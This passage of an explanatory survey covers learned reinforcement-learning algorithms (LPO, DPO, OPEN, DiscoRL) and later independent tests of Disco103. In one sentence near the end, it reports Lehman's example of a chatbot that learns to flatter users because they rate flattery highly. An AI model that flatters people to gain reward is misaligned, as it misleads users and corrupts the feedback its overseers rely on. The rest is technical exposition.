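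LPO's hand-written starting point, PPO's drift, probably mattered more to its results than the mirror learning guarantee. In a second experiment, LPO-Zero learned its drift from scratch on several Brax tasks, in a search that used 350 TPUs for two days. It rediscovered something like PPO's clipping, though only for negative advantages, and performed much worse than LPO even though both searches stayed within mirror learning. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the starting point, because LPO-Zero also had a larger network and different training tasks, and both methods were still improving when their searches ended.

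### From a network to a formula

LPO's inputs all derive from two numbers, ρ and A, so its behaviour can be shown in two dimensions. Lu and colleagues plotted how strongly the objective raises or lowers an action's probability at each point, and two features stood out.

The first was *rollback*. When an action looks bad and its probability has already fallen a long way, PPO stops lowering it. LPO raises it again, so the agent keeps trying the action occasionally. The second was *cautious optimism*. When an action looks good, LPO keeps raising its probability beyond PPO's limit, but by less and less, and nearly stops for extreme advantages, which may come from errors in the value function. Together, these features keep the policy more varied during training without an added bonus for variety.

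The designers then wrote both features as a formula, which they called Discovered Policy Optimisation, or DPO (no relation to Direct Preference Optimisation, a method for training language models):

drift = ReLU( (ρ − 1)A − α tanh( (ρ − 1)A/α ) ) if A ≥ 0

drift = ReLU( A log ρ − β tanh( A log ρ/β ) ) if A < 0

with α = 2 and β = 0.6.

In the first line, (ρ − 1)A is the gain from the change before the penalty is subtracted. The function tanh(x) is close to x near zero and levels off at 1, so α tanh(x/α) is close to x at first and levels off at α. The penalty is the difference between x and α tanh(x/α), where x is (ρ − 1)A. It is tiny for small changes and grows for large ones. Subtracting it keeps the agent's gain from exceeding 2, however far the agent raises the probability. With a larger advantage, the gain nears this limit after a smaller increase in probability.

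The rollback comes from the second line's use of log ρ in place of ρ − 1. As an action's probability shrinks towards zero, ρ − 1 can't go below −1, but log ρ falls without limit. The penalty therefore eventually grows faster than the gain, which pushes the probability back up. With an advantage of −1, this happens below about ρ = 0.56. In both lines, ReLU removes the penalty when the probability has moved in the wrong direction.

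Working out the slope of each objective with respect to ρ shows how the two algorithms differ. Positive numbers push the action's probability up.

| Advantage | ρ | PPO (ε = 0.2) | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 0.03 |
| −1 | 0.9 | −1 | −0.97 |
| −1 | 0.7 | 0 | −0.59 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.34 |

DPO matched LPO's performance in the tests, so whatever DPO left out of the learned network seems to have added little. For example, the network's slope had spikes near ρ = 1, but adding them to DPO's formula didn't help. A programmer can turn PPO into DPO by changing a few lines of code.

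Rollback predates LPO. *Proximal Policy Optimization Smoothed Algorithm* (Zhu and Rosendo, 2020) compared its own smoother clipping with an earlier, hand-written version of PPO with rollback. LPO added the asymmetry, with rollback for bad actions and gentle encouragement for good ones. In the version of LPO with a clock, Jackson and colleagues found the same pattern at the start of training, but by the end it had reversed, with rollback for good actions and none for bad ones. DPO can't make this switch because it has no clock.

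Lu and colleagues warn that their method could overfit to details of the surrounding code. They built LPO on Brax's version of PPO, which its programmers had designed to reduce running time rather than the amount of experience needed for training. DPO did not settle how to replace clipping, and *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes another alternative.

### OPEN: an optimiser for the difficulties of reinforcement learning

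LPO changes what the agent tries to maximise, but Adam still turns the gradients into parameter changes. Adam suits problems that stay the same during training, whereas a reinforcement learning agent's data changes with its behaviour. Learned optimisers from other fields have not helped much. VeLO, for example, took 4,000 TPU-months to train and does well in supervised learning but poorly in reinforcement learning.

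Goldie, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Can Learned Optimization Make Reinforcement Learning Less Difficult?*, gave OPEN signals about difficulties that researchers already knew. Besides each parameter's value, its current slope and running averages of past slopes, the optimiser receives

- the fraction of training completed, and how far the agent has got with the current batch
- the *dormancy* score of the neuron that the parameter feeds, which is its average activity divided by the average for its layer
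- the depth of the parameter's layer in the network.

A neuron with an average activity of 0.1 in a layer that averages 0.5 has a dormancy score of 0.2, and one that never fires scores 0. Neurons that score 0 tend to stay inactive for the rest of training.

A small recurrent network processes these inputs separately for each parameter and outputs three numbers, m, k and δ. The change to the parameter is

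c × m × exp(ck) + c × δ × random noise

with c = 0.001 in most of the experiments. The exponential lets modest outputs produce changes of very different sizes. The noise applies only to the policy and encourages exploration, and the optimiser controls how much there is. Finally, OPEN subtracts the average change across all parameters, which keeps training stable. The search rewarded only the agent's final return, so it had to work out for itself how to use the signals.

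Goldie and colleagues first trained a separate optimiser for each of five tasks, four MinAtar games and Ant, and tested it on that task. OPEN clearly beat every alternative on three of the MinAtar games. On the fourth, Space Invaders, it did about as well as Lion, an optimiser that an automated search had found earlier, and on Ant it roughly equalled the hand-written optimisers. They then trained one optimiser on all four games together. OPEN was the only learned optimiser with a higher combined score than Adam, scoring about twice as much as Adam on Asterix but slightly less on Freeway and Space Invaders. The search had divided each score by Adam's, which favoured games where Adam was weak.

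In the transfer tests, OPEN was trained on random grid worlds and Adam was tuned on the same worlds. OPEN beat Adam in all six kinds of held-out grid world and maze, with agents whose layers were between half and eight times the width used in training. Adam was tuned for the original width, so part of the gap may come from its settings transferring badly to other widths. In Craftax-Classic, a survival game with completely different rules, OPEN still did much better than the Adam tuned on grid worlds. It did slightly worse than an Adam tuned on Craftax-Classic itself, where PPO's settings had also been tuned. OPEN would therefore help on that game only when there is no time to tune.

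The signals seem to matter. Goldie and colleagues removed them one at a time, training 17 optimisers for each version on a shortened Breakout. Every removal lowered the return, and removing dormancy lowered it drastically. They tested the learned noise in Deep Sea, where an agent receives a large reward only if it moves right at every step, and each move right carries a small penalty. The noise helped in larger versions of Deep Sea and slightly hurt in smaller ones. OPEN also added more noise in the larger versions, although size was not one of its inputs.

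However, each main result rests on a single search, because the search for one optimiser took between 7 and about 60 days of graphics-card time. The comparisons also give agents equal experience rather than equal training time, and training with OPEN took 30–88% longer than with Adam, depending on the task and the optimiser's size. The 2025 comparison of search methods by Goldie and colleagues included both OPEN and LPO, and *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) tests OPEN where several agents learn together.

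### What the structure rules out

Human-designed structure reduced the training these searches needed and made their results easier to transfer. LPO needed one training task where Learned Policy Gradient needed fifteen, and it beat the algorithm it started from. But LPO can't change what the agent predicts. People chose the value function and the way of estimating advantages, and the search could change only how much the policy update relied on them. Jackson and colleagues note that LPO is limited to a much more restricted space than Learned Policy Gradient and may be less expressive. OPEN can move parameters in ways that no hand-written optimiser would, but it still uses gradients from PPO's objective (or, in one experiment, from another hand-written algorithm).

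Despite its structure, OPEN is harder to interpret than LPO. Lu and colleagues could turn LPO into a formula because it depends on only two quantities and has no memory, whereas OPEN has 19 inputs and a separate memory for every parameter. Goldie and colleagues could see that OPEN reduced its relative step sizes and noise as training went on, but they concede that it is hard to say more about how it works. OPEN also has no proof like mirror learning's, so only experiments support using it on a new task.

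Neither system improved the search that produced it. A later search could start from DPO, as LPO's started from PPO, but it would still use evolution strategies. OPEN is closer to being usable in the outer loop, because evolution strategies only estimate a gradient, which an optimiser such as Adam then turns into an update to the meta-parameters. A learned optimiser could in principle replace Adam there, but Goldie and colleagues tested OPEN only for training agents.

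## DiscoRL: a discovered rule that beat hand-designed ones on Atari

For DiscoRL, Google DeepMind returned to the wide kind of search used for Learned Policy Gradient, but ran it on real video games with a richer kind of agent and about 170 times as many core-hours. On Atari, agents trained with the resulting rule scored higher than agents trained with any published hand-designed algorithm.

Oh and colleagues published the work in 2025 as *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (*Nature*, volume 648). Five of the nine authors had also worked on Learned Policy Gradient. Their main results concern two rules: Disco57, which came from a search on the 57 Atari games, and Disco103, which came from a larger search on 103 environments.

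### What the agent predicts

A DiscoRL agent's neural network has five outputs:

- the policy π(s)
- a prediction vector y(s) for the current situation, with no preset meaning
- a prediction vector z(s, a) for each available action, also with no preset meaning
- an action value q(s, a), the expected return after taking action a
- an auxiliary policy prediction p(s, a), the agent's forecast of what its own policy will be one step after taking action a.

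Learned Policy Gradient had only the first two. The agent uses z to predict the consequences of each action separately, so in a game with 18 actions it produces 18 z vectors at every step. The search could in principle turn y into an ordinary state value and z into an action value, or turn them into quantities that nobody has named.

The vectors are also much larger. Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, describes the structure of the released rule, whose agents make predictions of 600 numbers where Learned Policy Gradient's made 30. Its agents represent a value as a set of probabilities over 601 bins, numbered from −300 to 300, on a compressed scale. For a positive return x, the position on this scale is

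√(x + 1) − 1 + 0.001x

so a return of 99 sits at about 9.1 and a return of 10,000 at about 109. To represent the first, the agent puts roughly 90% of the probability on bin 9 and 10% on bin 10. Atari scores range from single points to hundreds of thousands, and the compression lets one set of bins cover them.

### How the rule turns play into targets

The rule is a neural network, called the *meta-network*. It has 754,778 parameters, according to *disco-103*, a port of the released rule by the programmer Asystemoffields. Learned Policy Optimisation's network had 1,152.

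For each step in a short stretch of an agent's play, the meta-network receives the agent's outputs, the reward and a flag for the end of an episode. Like Learned Policy Gradient, it does not receive the screen as input, and it processes the steps in reverse order with a recurrent network, which here has 256 units. For each step, it outputs a target policy π̂ and target predictions ŷ and ẑ. It applies the same weights to every action, so the number of actions can vary.

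The agent then adjusts its parameters to reduce the sum

D(π̂, π) + D(ŷ, y) + D(ẑ, z) + D(q̂, q) + D(p̂, p)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The first three targets come from the meta-network. People specified the other two: q̂ comes from a standard formula for action values, and p̂ is simply the policy that the agent had at the next step.

For a policy with two actions, the first term works as follows. The agent currently goes left or right with equal probability, and the meta-network outputs a target of 80% left and 20% right. The divergence is

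0.8 × log(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.5) = 0.193

The agent's network scores each action and converts the scores into probabilities. The slope of the divergence with respect to each score is the current probability minus the target, which is −0.3 for left and +0.3 for right. A downhill step of size 1 raises the score for left by 0.3 and lowers the score for right by the same amount. The probability of going left rises to 64.6%, and the divergence falls to 0.057.

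In Learned Policy Gradient, the rule supplied one number per step, which could only make the chosen action more or less likely. DiscoRL's rule supplies a whole target policy. If an agent went left and did badly, the rule can raise the probability of a specific alternative, using the agent's predictions about actions it didn't take.

### Why targets can do more than a loss

Some earlier discovery systems searched for a single loss, a formula that gives one number to minimize. Oh and colleagues argue that producing targets is strictly more expressive, as bootstrapping shows.

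If an agent predicts y₁ = 2 in one situation and y₂ = 5 in the next, a bootstrapping rule moves y₁ towards y₂ and leaves y₂ alone, because the later prediction is usually better informed. With a step size of 0.1, y₁ becomes 2.3 and y₂ stays at 5. Gradient descent on the obvious loss, ½(y₁ − y₂)², changes both predictions, so y₁ becomes 2.3 but y₂ drops to 4.7, towards the usually less informed prediction.

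No other loss would work either. The rule's change to y₁ depends on y₂, while its change to y₂ is always zero. If both changes were slopes of one smooth function, the effect of y₂ on the first slope would have to equal the effect of y₁ on the second, but only the second effect is zero. Programmers avoid this problem by having their software treat y₂ as a constant when it computes the slope, and a target does this automatically.

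The meta-network gives up little flexibility by setting targets instead of a loss. The slope of the divergence with respect to the agent's scores is the prediction minus the target, so by choosing the target, the meta-network can push those scores in any direction that a loss on the same outputs could, at least for small steps.

### A memory that lasts for the agent's lifetime

The recurrent network that processes a stretch of play keeps no memory of earlier stretches. Some useful quantities, such as the typical size of rewards in a game or how quickly an agent is improving, take much longer to measure. DiscoRL therefore has a second recurrent network, with 128 units, which runs from one update of the agent to the next and keeps its memory for the agent's whole lifetime.

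This network works from a summary of the data. In *disco-torch*, a port published by asystemoffields, it receives averages over the whole batch of experience and strengthens or weakens signals in the rest of the rule through a multiplicative gate. DiscoRL has no clock like the one Jackson and colleagues added to Learned Policy Gradient, but the search can use the lifetime memory to build something similar or to adapt to the scale of the rewards. Luo later tested what the memory does by freezing, erasing and transplanting it.

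### Searching with 128 agents

The search for Disco57 began with a random meta-network, which is a random update rule. It then repeated these steps:

1. Each of 128 agents plays its own copy of one of the 57 games and learns with the current meta-network for 20 updates.
2. The updated agents play on, and an ordinary actor-critic algorithm estimates how a small change in each agent's parameters would affect its return.
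3. The outer loop carries these slopes back through the 20 updates, to find how a small change in the meta-parameters would have affected the return.
4. It combines the meta-gradients from all the agents and adjusts the meta-network.

Each agent keeps learning through successive adjustments to the rule until its lifetime ends, after 20, 50, 100 or 200 million steps, and a new agent with random parameters replaces it. Mixing lifetimes keeps both beginners and experienced players in the population, so the search can't settle on a rule that suits only one of these groups. *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) repeats the procedure on a small scale with shorter lifetimes.

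It doesn't remove short-horizon bias, though, because twenty updates is still a tiny part of an agent's lifetime, even though it is four times the window used in the 2020 search.

Even this window requires a lot of memory. Oh and colleagues reduced memory use by storing only some intermediate results and recomputing the rest, using lower-precision numbers where they could, and moving parameters out of the processors' memory until they needed them. They also made the whole system deterministic, so they could stop a search, restart it from a saved state and get exactly the same result.

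A game that awards thousands of points can outweigh one that awards single points, so the designers rescaled each agent's advantages using their running average and spread. They also added two penalties to the outer objective. One kept y and z from becoming too certain too early, and the other discouraged target policies far from the agent's recent behaviour, because such targets can make the agent collapse.

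Gaspard limited the size of each agent's meta-gradient and passed it through a separate copy of Adam before averaging. If one agent's meta-gradient for some meta-parameter is 1,000 and another's is −1, their plain average is 499.5, which is almost entirely determined by the first agent. Adam divides each meta-gradient by its typical size, so the two would cancel.

### What people designed by hand

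The search determines how the meta-network turns experience into three of the five targets. People chose the rest.

| Part of the system | What people chose |
|---|---|
| Agent's outputs | The five kinds of output and their sizes |
| Target for action values | Retrace |
| Target for the auxiliary policy prediction | The agent's policy at the next step |
| Distance between outputs and targets | Kullback–Leibler divergence |
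| Optimiser for the agents | Adam |
| Objective of the outer loop | An actor-critic method with V-trace |
| Optimiser for the meta-network | Adam |
| Conditions of the search | The games, the agents' lifetimes and the 20-update window |

Retrace and V-trace both deal with experience that an agent collected under an older version of its policy. An action value should reflect the rewards that the current policy would collect, but the stored rewards followed from the old policy's choices. Retrace gives later rewards less weight if the current policy is less likely than the old one to reach them. For instance, if the old policy chose the next action 80% of the time and the current one would choose it 40%, what happened after that action counts for at most half as much, and after a second such action, at most a quarter. V-trace, which IMPALA introduced, applies similar capped weights to state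 values. DiscoRL's outer loop uses V-trace to help estimate how well the agents are doing.

The discovered part also uses hand-designed quantities. Asystemoffields lists advantages, which are calculated from the agent's value estimates, among the inputs to the released meta-network. Meta-training therefore only has to find a good use for the comparison between an action and the average, rather than discover the comparison itself.

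The discovered rule trains the agents, while the actor-critic method and Adam train the meta-network throughout the search. Neither of these methods changes as the rule gets better, so the search produces more capable agents without improving the method that finds the rule.

### Atari

Oh and colleagues froze Disco57 and used it to train new agents from scratch. On the 57 Atari games, these agents reached an interquartile mean of 13.86.

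An interquartile mean drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. The scores are on the same scale as before, except that human play is written as 1 instead of 100%. If eight games had scores of 0.1, 0.5, 1, 2, 4, 8, 20 and 100, the plain average would be about 17, mostly because of the 100. The interquartile mean would be the average of 1, 2, 4 and 8, or 3.75. It uses more of the data than the median, which is 3 here, and is less sensitive to one very high score than the plain average. The earlier Atari figures for STACX and MuZero were medians, so they shouldn't be compared with 13.86.

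Disco57 also beat MuZero and needed less running time. Unlike MuZero, a DiscoRL agent doesn't search through possible futures before each move.

The Atari record is uncertain for two reasons. First, each result comes from only two training runs per game. That is too few to judge results on a single game, where luck can make a large difference, although much of this luck averages out over 57 games. Second, these runs measure only how much agents vary under one finished rule, Disco57. Another search from a different random meta-network might produce a better or worse rule, and repeated training runs with Disco57 can't show how large the difference would be.

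The other reason is that Disco57 came from a search on these same 57 games. The final test used new agents, but the rule has enough parameters (754,778) to fit patterns specific to Atari games. Hand-designed algorithms have a milder version of this advantage, because researchers spent a decade testing their ideas on Atari and keeping what worked. Still, the record alone can't show that the search found a generally better way to learn.

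### Games outside the search

The held-out environments matter more for that. ProcGen has 16 games, and DMLab-30 has 30 first-person tasks in three-dimensional worlds. Crafter is a survival game. NetHack is a very difficult dungeon game in which one playthrough can last many thousands of moves. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares, and one careless push can make a puzzle unsolvable.

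The search for Disco103 used the 57 Atari games plus 16 ProcGen and 30 DMLab-30 environments, for a total of 103. ProcGen and DMLab-30 were held-out benchmarks for Disco57 but training environments for Disco103.

| Benchmark | Disco57 | Disco103 |
|---|---|---|
| Atari | In the search; interquartile mean of 13.86 | In the search; about the same |
| ProcGen | Held out; beat the published methods in the comparison | In the search; better than Disco57 |
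| DMLab-30 | Held out | In the search; better than Disco57 |
| Crafter | Held out; competitive | Held out; about human level |
| NetHack | Held out; third place on the leaderboard of a 2021 contest | Held out; better than Disco57 |
| Sokoban | Held out | Held out; close to MuZero |

Disco57's result on ProcGen is the most convincing evidence of transfer. The rule had never trained an agent on any of these games, but it beat algorithms that people had developed with such benchmarks in mind. The NetHack result is also impressive. Contest entrants often gave their agents extra rewards for useful steps or divided the game into smaller tasks by hand, while the DiscoRL agents had neither kind of help. However, the leaderboard dated from 2021, so third place there doesn't mean third place among 2025 methods.

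Sokoban is also a good test because it seems to require planning, which MuZero does explicitly and DiscoRL doesn't. Disco103 still nearly matched MuZero on it.

The rules also worked for agents with many more parameters and more experience than those in the search. A search can therefore save compute by using small agents, and people can then apply the rule to large ones.

All these tasks have a fixed list of actions. *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), an independent commentary, points out that the results don't establish the same advantage in robotics or other continuous control. The meta-network produces a target probability for each action, and a robot that can set a motor to any force between −1 and 1 has no such list. Dividing the range into just ten steps for each of eight motors would give 100 million combinations. Learned Policy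 Optimisation, which came from a walking robot, doesn't have this problem.

### What made the rule better

Oh and colleagues repeated the search with parts of the system removed or changed. It produced much worse rules without the value function, and worse rules without the predictions that have no preset meaning. Leaving the meaning of some predictions open therefore helped the search, but the search also needed the value function, a concept people had worked out decades earlier.

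This partly reverses a 2020 finding that Learned Policy Gradient did better with predictions whose meaning wasn't fixed in advance than with a value function. DiscoRL uses both, so some of its advantage over Learned Policy Gradient comes from building more human knowledge into the search, even though the space of possible rules also grew.

When the team ran the search on simple grid worlds, like those used for Learned Policy Gradient, and kept the rest of the method the same, the resulting rule did poorly on Atari. The richer agent and larger meta-network therefore can't explain Disco57's success by themselves. Searching on grid worlds with a few objects does little to produce a rule that can handle misleading images, long delays or rewards of very different sizes.

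The results partly support the 2020 suggestion that more training worlds might be enough. The discovered rules improved as the search included more games, but the games also had to be complex.

Disco103 fits the same pattern, but comparing it with Disco57 doesn't isolate the effect of the extra environments, because its search also used 206 agents instead of 128 and almost twice the compute. Disco103 improved on ProcGen and DMLab-30, but its search had trained on those tasks. Its better scores on Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban are more informative. The wider range of environments is a plausible cause of those, though the extra compute may also have helped.

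### What the predictions mean

The designers gave y and z no predefined meaning, so they had to work out afterwards what the two had come to represent during the search. They studied Disco57, and several tests gave consistent results.

They first looked at when the predictions changed during play. Some rose sharply shortly before important events, such as a large reward. Others rose before a change in the policy's *entropy*, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the actions. A policy that chooses between two actions with equal probability has an entropy of 0.69, which falls to 0.33 if it chooses one of them with 90% probability.

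The predictions contained information about large future rewards and future entropy that the policy and the value function captured less well. A conventional value function adds up all future rewards, so one large reward soon can produce the same value as many small ones spread over time. A separate signal for large rewards would let the rule treat the two cases differently. The use of future entropy is less obvious. It may help the rule identify moments when the agent will be undecided, where better predictions would make the most difference, but the analysis doesn't establish this.

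The predictions also depended on different parts of the screen than the policy and value function did. A policy needs to respond to whatever matters for the next action, such as a nearby enemy, while a prediction about later events can depend on an object the agent doesn't yet need to react to.

The designers also tested for bootstrapping by changing the agent's predictions at a later step and measuring the effect on the targets for an earlier one. The targets changed strongly, which wouldn't happen if the rule calculated them from rewards alone. The rule therefore bootstraps, as Learned Policy Gradient did, but the predictions DiscoRL bootstraps aren't simply equivalent to values.

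These tests show what information the predictions contain and that the rule uses them. They don't show how a prediction of future entropy changes the target policy in a given situation, and there is no formula that could replace the network the way DPO's formula could replace Learned Policy Optimisation. The only way to find out whether the rule will work on a new task is to try it.

### Is a search cheaper than research?

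The two searches required the following resources.

| | Disco57 | Disco103 |
|---|---|---|
| Environments | 57 | 103 |
| Agents | 128 | 206 |
| TPUv3 cores | 1,024 | 2,048 |
| Hours | 64 | 60 |
| Core-hours | 65,536 | 122,880 |

Learned Policy Gradient's search took about 384 core-hours. VeLO, at the other end, took 4,000 TPU-months, against about 90 core-months for Disco57.

Oh and colleagues present the search as more efficient than manual research. The best version of Disco57 appeared after about 600 million steps per game. A standard Atari experiment takes 200 million steps, so the search used about as much experience as three experiments per game, or 171 in total. Gaspard puts the total at roughly 34.2 billion steps.

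By this measure the claim is reasonable. Comparing two versions of an algorithm on all 57 games, with two runs of each, takes 228 experiments, and developing a record-breaking algorithm takes more than one such comparison. The search for Disco57 doesn't look expensive either. If a core-hour cost one dollar, it would cost about $66,000, less than many machine-learning researchers earn in a year.

But counting steps of experience understates how much computing the search used. Each step requires more computing than a step in an ordinary experiment, because the outer loop also has to calculate how 20 updates depended on the meta-parameters. The figure of 600 million steps also counts only the steps taken to find the best rule in a successful search. It leaves out earlier attempts, the searches for the ablations and the final tests on six benchmarks.

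It also leaves out the researchers' work. Learned Policy Gradient appeared in 2020 and DiscoRL in 2025, though TalkRL's interview *David Silver @ RCL 2024* shows that Silver, a DiscoRL author, had already presented a version of the result at a conference in 2024. In between, people designed the new agent, worked out how to stabilise the outer loop and wrote software to run it on a thousand cores. The search also relied on Retrace, V-trace, Adam and the value function, all of which people developed by hand.

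A fairer comparison would set the whole DiscoRL project against a hand-design project of similar size, but nobody has the figures for that. The narrower claim is more plausible. Now that the system exists, another search may well take fewer resources than having people find an equally large improvement by hand. Disco103 is some evidence for this, since the team got a more general rule largely by adding environments and compute.

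Using a finished rule takes far less computation than finding one. Google DeepMind's official code release, *DiscoRL* (2025), includes the weights of Disco103 and programs for training agents with the rule and for running new searches. The only environments included are two versions of Catch, a simple game in which the player moves a paddle to catch a falling object. Anyone repeating the original searches has to supply the games and the hardware, and Google DeepMind does not plan to actively maintain the code.

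### From a better rule to self-improvement

Oh and colleagues suggest that automated methods may come to lead the design of reinforcement learning algorithms, but they don't claim that DiscoRL opens the way to open-ended self-improvement. Lehman (2025), a machine-learning researcher, stresses in a *Nature* commentary that the work doesn't show that algorithms are about to improve themselves without human guidance.

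His main reason is that people designed the space of possible rules, and a search can't leave it. In his view, that space was the conceptual advance in DiscoRL, because it was wide enough to contain new algorithms and smooth enough to search. DiscoRL can find new things to predict, but it can't drop the policy, replace the divergence with another kind of update or have agents learn without rewards. Reaching a very different conception of reinforcement learning would take new human ideas.

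DiscoRL also takes the reward as given and searches only for a better way to pursue it. For many practical tasks, the hard part is writing down a reward that captures what people want. Lehman's example is a chatbot that flatters its users because they rate flattery highly. A better update rule wouldn't fix this, and might make the chatbot learn to flatter sooner.

Lehman also doubts that meta-gradients can produce boundless innovation, because they improve a rule through a sequence of small steps. This objection seems weaker, since small steps turned a random network into a rule that predicts future entropy, a prediction nobody had specified. A more serious limitation is that the search follows a single path. It changes one meta-network in whatever direction helps within the next 20 updates, so it is unlikely to find an idea that makes agents worse before it makes them much better. Lehman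 suggests exploring more varied ideas with language models that write code or with evolutionary methods.

As with Learned Policy Gradient, one could replace the actor-critic method in the outer loop with the discovered rule, search again, and see whether the next rule is better.

However, there is a technical obstacle: the outer loop needs an estimate of how a small change in an agent's parameters would affect its return, which a policy gradient is designed to provide. Disco57 instead provides targets that help an agent over a long period of learning. Following these targets may train the agent better, but the resulting parameter updates do not necessarily give a good estimate of that effect, and a poor estimate would make the meta-gradient point in the wrong direction.

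Settling whether the choice of outer-loop method matters would require running two searches, one with the actor-critic method in the outer loop and one with Disco57. At the scale of the original search, this comparison would take about 131,000 core-hours.

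## What independent tests of the released DiscoRL rule found

Google DeepMind's release of Disco103 let other researchers try the rule on tasks its designers hadn't chosen, and three studies did so in 2026. Haomin Luo, of the University of Cambridge, interfered with the rule's lifetime memory while agents were learning. In *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, Luo and Ersha Li placed Disco103 agents beside partners that were also learning. Octave Gaspard, an independent researcher, repeated the discovery process on randomly generated games and used Disco103 for comparison.

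All three studies used little compute. Most of their agents had small networks and trained for 100,000 to 4 million steps, while agents in DiscoRL's own search trained for 20 to 200 million. A weak result may therefore come from short training rather than from the rule.

### A memory for the size of rewards

Luo held the meta-parameters fixed and changed only the memory that the rule keeps over an agent's lifetime. Luo reset this memory to zero after every update, froze it at a chosen moment, or replaced it with another agent's.

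In the main experiment, Luo multiplied every reward in the game of Catch by a constant between 0.001 and 1,000. This changes the size of the numbers the rule receives but not the best way to play. Luo divided the constant out again when scoring the agents, so that random play always scored 0 and perfect play 1. With the memory working, agents averaged at least 0.8 at all seven multipliers tested. With the memory held at zero, they did so only at multipliers from 1 to 1,000, so the memory helped when rewards were small.

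The exact figure of six could easily change, because it depends on agents exceeding 0.8 at the smallest reward size. In a second experiment, run on different graphics cards, agents with a working memory averaged only 0.68 at that size.

That second experiment tested what the memory contains. Luo trained donor agents for 400 updates, moved their memories into new agents, and had those agents learn Catch with rewards a thousandth of the normal size. Some agents could update the transferred memory as they learned, while others had it reset to its transferred state after every update.

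| Source of the borrowed memory | Score if the memory can change | Score if it stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Donor with the same small rewards | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Donor with rewards a million times larger | 0.53 | 0.02 |
| Random numbers | 0.68 | 0.44 |

A fixed memory borrowed from agents with the wrong reward size did much worse than random numbers, so the memory must hold information specific to the size of the rewards. Letting the memory change recovered some of the lost performance. When the new agents had large rewards, all the borrowed memories worked equally well. Each score comes from only 12 agents, so the smaller differences in the table could be chance.

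The rule seems to collect this information early. On a larger Catch board, agents trained for 20,000 updates reached a final score of 0.974 with the memory working and 0.790 with it zeroed. Freezing the memory after the first 400 updates gave 0.951. So on this task, the memory behaves more like an initial calibration than like the clock that other researchers added to Learned Policy Gradient.

Besides the memory, the rule uses running averages of its advantages and prediction errors to adjust to reward size. Freezing those averages in Catch narrowed the range of reward sizes that agents could handle to four orders of magnitude. In the MinAtar version of Breakout, agents handled all five reward sizes tested even when the memory stayed at zero. Luo also looked for the directions within the memory that carry the useful information, but found no clear effect for any of them.

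### Small tasks against older algorithms

On the larger Catch board, Disco103 scored 0.974, A2C 0.970, PPO 0.908 and DQN 0.884. DQN is a hand-written algorithm that applies Q-learning with a neural network, which it trains on random samples of past experience stored in a *replay buffer*. Disco103 reached 0.995 with a smaller learning rate, but even then its lead over A2C was within the margin of error.

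DQN's buffer strongly affected the results of a test of how agents adapt to change. Halfway through training on Catch, after 87,000 steps, Luo reversed the effects of the actions and averaged each agent's score over the remaining 87,000 steps. Disco103 appeared to recover much better than DQN, with an average score 0.516 higher, but its buffer held only 28,672 steps of experience, while DQN's held 100,000. For the first 50,000 steps after the reversal, most of the experience in DQN's buffer came from the old version of the game.

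When the actions were reversed, DQN beat Disco103 by 0.090 with buffers of equal size. It won by 0.315 when Luo emptied DQN's buffer at the moment of the reversal, though an agent could do this for itself only if it knew that the task had changed. Disco103's apparent advantage after this reversal therefore came from forgetting old data sooner. When Luo moved the rewards instead, Disco103 still led with equal buffers, but its lead fell from 0.484 to 0.070.

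Disco103 was no better at exploration than A2C or DQN in Deep Sea, a task where every move towards the reward carries a small penalty. All three solved it in most of their 15 runs up to a depth of 12 and became unreliable beyond that, while PPO managed only a depth of 8.

| Depth | Disco103 | A2C | DQN | Random play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 11 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 13 of 15 | 100 of 100 |
| 14 | 6 of 15 | 12 of 15 | 5 of 15 | 75 of 100 |
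| 16 | 0 of 15 | 5 of 15 | 3 of 15 | 32 of 100 |

Disco103 agents found the reward less often than agents that moved at random, probably because a learner encounters the penalties long before it finds the reward, and so learns to avoid the moves that lead there. A search for learning rules could in principle have found one that avoids this problem, but Disco103 shows no sign of doing so. Finding the reward also didn't guarantee that an agent would learn to reach it reliably. At a depth of 14, A2C found the reward in 12 runs, but its typical success rate at the end of training was zero.

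Gaspard compared Disco103 with DQN on six human-designed games. In Acrobot the agent swings a two-jointed arm upwards, and in LunarLander it lands a spacecraft. The other four are Atari games, in which agents received the console's 128 bytes of memory instead of the screen. Five agents per algorithm trained on each game for 4 million steps. The table also gives scores for a rule with random meta-parameters, which show how well agents do with an untrained rule.

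| Game | Random rule | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | −185 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 441 | 389 |

Disco103 beat DQN on Qbert and Seaquest, but only the Qbert result is reasonably convincing, because the lead on Seaquest is small compared with the differences between individual DQN agents. The four Atari games were among the 103 environments used in the search that produced Disco103, although in a different form. DQN beat Disco103 on both Acrobot and LunarLander, which were not used in that search.

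These results show that DiscoRL's advantage over hand-designed algorithms doesn't automatically carry over to small agents and short training. Someone who needs to solve a small control problem has little reason to prefer Disco103 to DQN. The results don't contradict DiscoRL's Atari record, which came from much larger networks that learned from images for far longer. The comparison was slightly unfair to Disco103, because its agents still sampled actions from their policies in the final test, while DQN always took the action it rated highest.

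Other small comparisons were just as mixed. With rewards at their normal size, Luo found no clear difference between Disco103 and PPO on the MinAtar version of Breakout, but PPO did better on Freeway. In two tasks without separate episodes, Disco103 beat DQN in one (0.94 to 0.77) and lost to it in the other (0.73 to 0.96).

Luo's attempt to use full-size Atari failed, and none of 30 agents improved by even two points at Pong. Luo checked one of the networks after a million steps and found that no neuron in its first layer responded to any of 18 test observations, so the network couldn't tell the screens apart. Since Disco103 came from a search that included Pong, the fault probably lies in Luo's training set-up rather than in the rule.

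### Learning beside another learner

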